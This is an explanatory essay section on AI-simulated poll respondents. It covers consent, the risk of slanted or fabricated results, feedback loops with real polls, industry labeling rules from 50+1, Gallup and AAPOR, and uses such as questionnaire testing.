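Digital twins also raise a question of consent for the people they copy. Under AAPOR's code of ethics, participants may decline any question. A twin will answer questions the person might have refused, such as those about abortion or a family member's arrest. Simile pays people and obtains their consent, but agreeing to an interview about one's life is different from agreeing to every question a client might later ask. A perfectly accurate twin would make this problem worse, because it would reveal the person's true answer.

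### Who controls the figures

Recht says a researcher with a simulator can create "whichever publics they imagine". Tangermann, in *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, quotes a related warning from Recht's essay with Weatherby that simulated polls could influence public opinion instead of just reporting it. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a Syracuse University professor who studies political campaigns, explains how this might happen. Politicians would ask AI what the public thinks and repeat the answer in their speeches, and the public would then take its cues from them.

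Heartland Forward's use of its figures was a small step in this direction. Its release says that 78.8 percent of Americans support more federal funding to reduce maternal mortality, under a heading that says the public is ready to act. A lawmaker who believed it would feel pressure from the public, even though nobody had asked the public for its views.

A builder can slant a simulation without inventing any data, by trying several models, personas and prompts and publishing the result that suits the client. Suppose 20 defensible set-ups give answers that vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest will typically be about 9 points too high. At the price paid in the Singapore study, about $5 per 1,000 questionnaires, running all 20 with 1,000 agents each would cost about $100, whereas a pollster who wants a new result has to pay for another survey.

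Pollsters have some of the same freedom. Morris's own choice of weights could move the Democrats' lead by 2 points. Some people who publish polls make them up.

#### Fabricated polls of people

In August 2026, Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass cited a new poll as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum". The poll came from Median Strategies, a previously unknown organization that soon admitted to the Los Angeles Times that the results were fake, according to PBS News' *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (2026). The organization said it had been running a social experiment.

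Wedgewood Polls lasted longer. It released its first poll in June, on Louisiana's Senate primary, then published a series of general election polls, which The New York Times, 50+1 and other sites included in their averages. On 20 October, after 50+1 asked about irregularities in its data, Wedgewood admitted that it had fabricated the data. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, say that they had vetted the firm by asking who ran it, confirming that one of the two people named had worked in polling, and reviewing its methodology statement in detail. Wedgewood had also collected donations for crowdfunded polls and sent them raw data, which turned out to be fraudulent.

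These cases weaken any claim that a poll is trustworthy because it says it interviewed people. An openly labeled simulation is more honest than a fabricated survey, and it may well be more accurate. But an honest simulation has no answers from the public even when it follows its method, whereas a fabricated survey lacks them because someone broke the rules of polling. AAPOR (2026) condemned Median Strategies, arguing that legitimate polls rest on responses from the public. An AI simulation would not meet that standard either.

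Polls of people also offer more to check. Outsiders can ask a pollster for the raw data, the interview dates and the source of the sample. An investigation of Wedgewood's raw data exposed the firm five days after it had shared them. Outsiders can rerun a simulation if its builders publish the prompts, as Verasight did for THESEUS, but Aaru's statement in the Heartland Forward release barely explains how its model works. AI also makes fraud easier. According to Strength In Numbers, anyone with a little coding skill can now use it to produce a convincing release with results for subgroups.

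If a simulation were perfectly accurate, its builder could not slant it without making it less accurate, so the argument about control would be much weaker. But the public would still have to know that it was accurate, and someone other than the builder would have to check this by surveying people.

### Learning from polls while replacing them

AI respondents depend on human surveys. Morris warns on 50+1 that this could create a feedback loop, in which simulations are based on polls that themselves include simulations, until actual opinion gets lost.

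How fast that happens depends on how many real people remain. Suppose a series of polls has shown 60 percent support for a policy, and true support then drops to 50 percent. Each new poll mixes people, who answer accurately, with AI respondents, who repeat the last published figure. If $s$ is the share of AI respondents, the error after $t$ polls is

$$10\times s^{t}\ \text{points}$$

| AI share of each poll | First new poll | Second | Third |
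|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (the Public Sentiment Institute's share) | 52.3% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 58.1% | 57.3% |
| 100% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

In this example, the polls soon catch up with a change in public opinion if a minority of respondents are AI, but never do if all of them are. The example exaggerates the danger, because a real model could also learn about the change from the news or from what people write online. Still, it shows that the loop is harmful mainly when simulations replace most human polling.

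Wedgewood's numbers spread in a similar way. Innovating for the Public Good had been recording how seven AI and search services answered voters' questions about 63 competitive races, and reported the results in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026). Of about 152,000 answers collected between 24 July and 20 October, 869 quoted a Wedgewood poll, across 15 of the races. The services had found the numbers on sites that collect polls, including 50+1, rather than on Wedgewood's own website. None of the reviewed answers about Georgia's races questioned the pollster.

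These were chatbots answering voters' questions, not AI respondents, and 869 is less than 1 percent of the answers. But simulated voters that read the news, like Aaru's, could pick up false figures the same way, and their answers would then seem to confirm the fake poll.

Builders can avoid the loop by continuing to interview people, as Simile and Gallup do, but someone has to pay for the interviews. A company that buys a $5 simulation benefits from earlier surveys without helping to pay for the next one, and if enough clients do the same, there will be fewer surveys to learn from. If simulations were perfectly accurate today, the loop would have done no harm so far, but there would still be reason to doubt that the accuracy would last.

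### The rules that organizations have adopted

50+1 has the strictest rule. It does not collect any result that includes AI respondents, even if most answers came from people. Pew interviews only real people for its reports and uses AI respondents only in experiments.

Gallup allows more, but it keeps simulated responses out of its published population estimates and tracking research. It also promises to state whether results came from people or a simulation, and to avoid language that implies people were measured directly. Marlar and Ritter acknowledge that the technology could erode public trust. The pledge permits simulated estimates that a client buys and does not publish, and it does not bind Simile, which can describe its own results as it likes.

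AAPOR's members amended their code of ethics in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines respondents as human beings and says researchers should not use words like "poll" and "survey" for data created by AI. Anyone who publishes a study with AI-generated responses must explain how they produced them, give the number of human responses and disclose how people checked the AI's output. Any description of a sample that mixes people and AI must make this clear. In the notes to its March draft, AAPOR explained that readers need to know where the answers came from as AI-generated content becomes more common.

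| Organization | Results from AI alone | People and AI mixed | Labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50+1 | Not collected | Not collected | Not a poll |
| Gallup | Not for published population estimates | No separate rule | Never presented as human answers |
| AAPOR | Permitted with an explanation of the method | Permitted if the reader is told | Not to be called a poll or survey |

Heartland Forward's release, the worse of the two March cases, would have broken the June code by using the words "poll" and "respondents" for a simulation. The Public Sentiment Institute would probably have complied, because it stated how many of its respondents were human. Under the code, the word "poll" implies that people are the primary source of the data, and 77 percent of the Institute's sample were people.

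AAPOR's rule on wording also makes the label less likely to be lost than a methodology note does. A reporter who leaves out the methodology note on the last page of a release will usually keep the word in its title, so if "simulation" is in the title, it will probably be in the story too. But AAPOR cannot compel companies outside the association to follow its code, and the code does not apply to journalists who write about their results.

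### Uses that both sides accept

Critics and supporters largely agree that language models can help test questionnaires. Rothschild and colleagues describe a procedure in which researchers have a model fill in a draft survey many times, sometimes with different personas, to find ambiguous wording, combinations of answers that lead to the wrong next question, and sections that take too long. The researchers then correct the draft and send it to real people. Gallup sees the same use for its agents, and Morris, who refuses to count simulations as polls, grants that they are useful for many purposes.

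The ethical objections hardly apply here, because no reader sees the AI answers and the people who take the final survey still give their own opinions. Mistakes also do less harm, although Rothschild and colleagues warn that unrealistic AI answers could lead researchers to write worse questions. For example, a model may give a sensible answer to a clumsily worded question that would confuse many people.

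There is less agreement about mixing AI and human answers in the results. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who leads a research lab at Princeton University, told Key that a well-established method for combining them can make existing surveys more powerful, and called it "kind of like magic". The correction Recht described works on this principle, using a human sample to find and remove the model's average error. The Public Sentiment Institute instead counted AI agents as extra people, which kept their errors in the results.

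The gain depends on how well the model predicts differences between people. If predictions cost almost nothing and $\rho$ is their correlation with people's answers, the best version of the correction makes $n$ interviews as precise as

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^{2}}$$

interviews without it. At a correlation of 0.2, the average that the Columbia team found for its twins, 373 interviews would be worth 389. At 0.6, they would be worth 583. The method therefore offers little with weak twins and a good deal with strong ones, and in both cases people's answers determine where the estimate ends up.

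Political campaigns fall in between. Karpas summarizes rules for simulated focus groups proposed by Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab. Under these rules, a party should not use simulated groups to learn how voters understand politics, because they lack the silences and embarrassment of a real conversation. It may use them to help make minor, reversible decisions, such as which ideas to discuss at an internal meeting, but not to decide whether to enter an alliance with another party.

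Some people who build simulations are just as cautious. James He, co-founder of the startup Artificial Societies, told Key that politicians should speak to real people because they need to feel "the pain and the joy" of those they represent. He still wants policymakers to consult a simulated society before making decisions that affect hundreds of millions of people, provided they also talk to some of those people. Governments have a practical reason to use simulations, since a minister could test an unpopular tax without leaking it to the press. But Jon Nash, whose company Prime Radiant makes simulated voters for campaigns, said that policymakers have little interest in synthetic evidence because it lacks credibility. Policymakers also have more reason to be careful than companies do, because the public has to live with a policy based on a bad simulation, while a company ends up with a product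 nobody wants.
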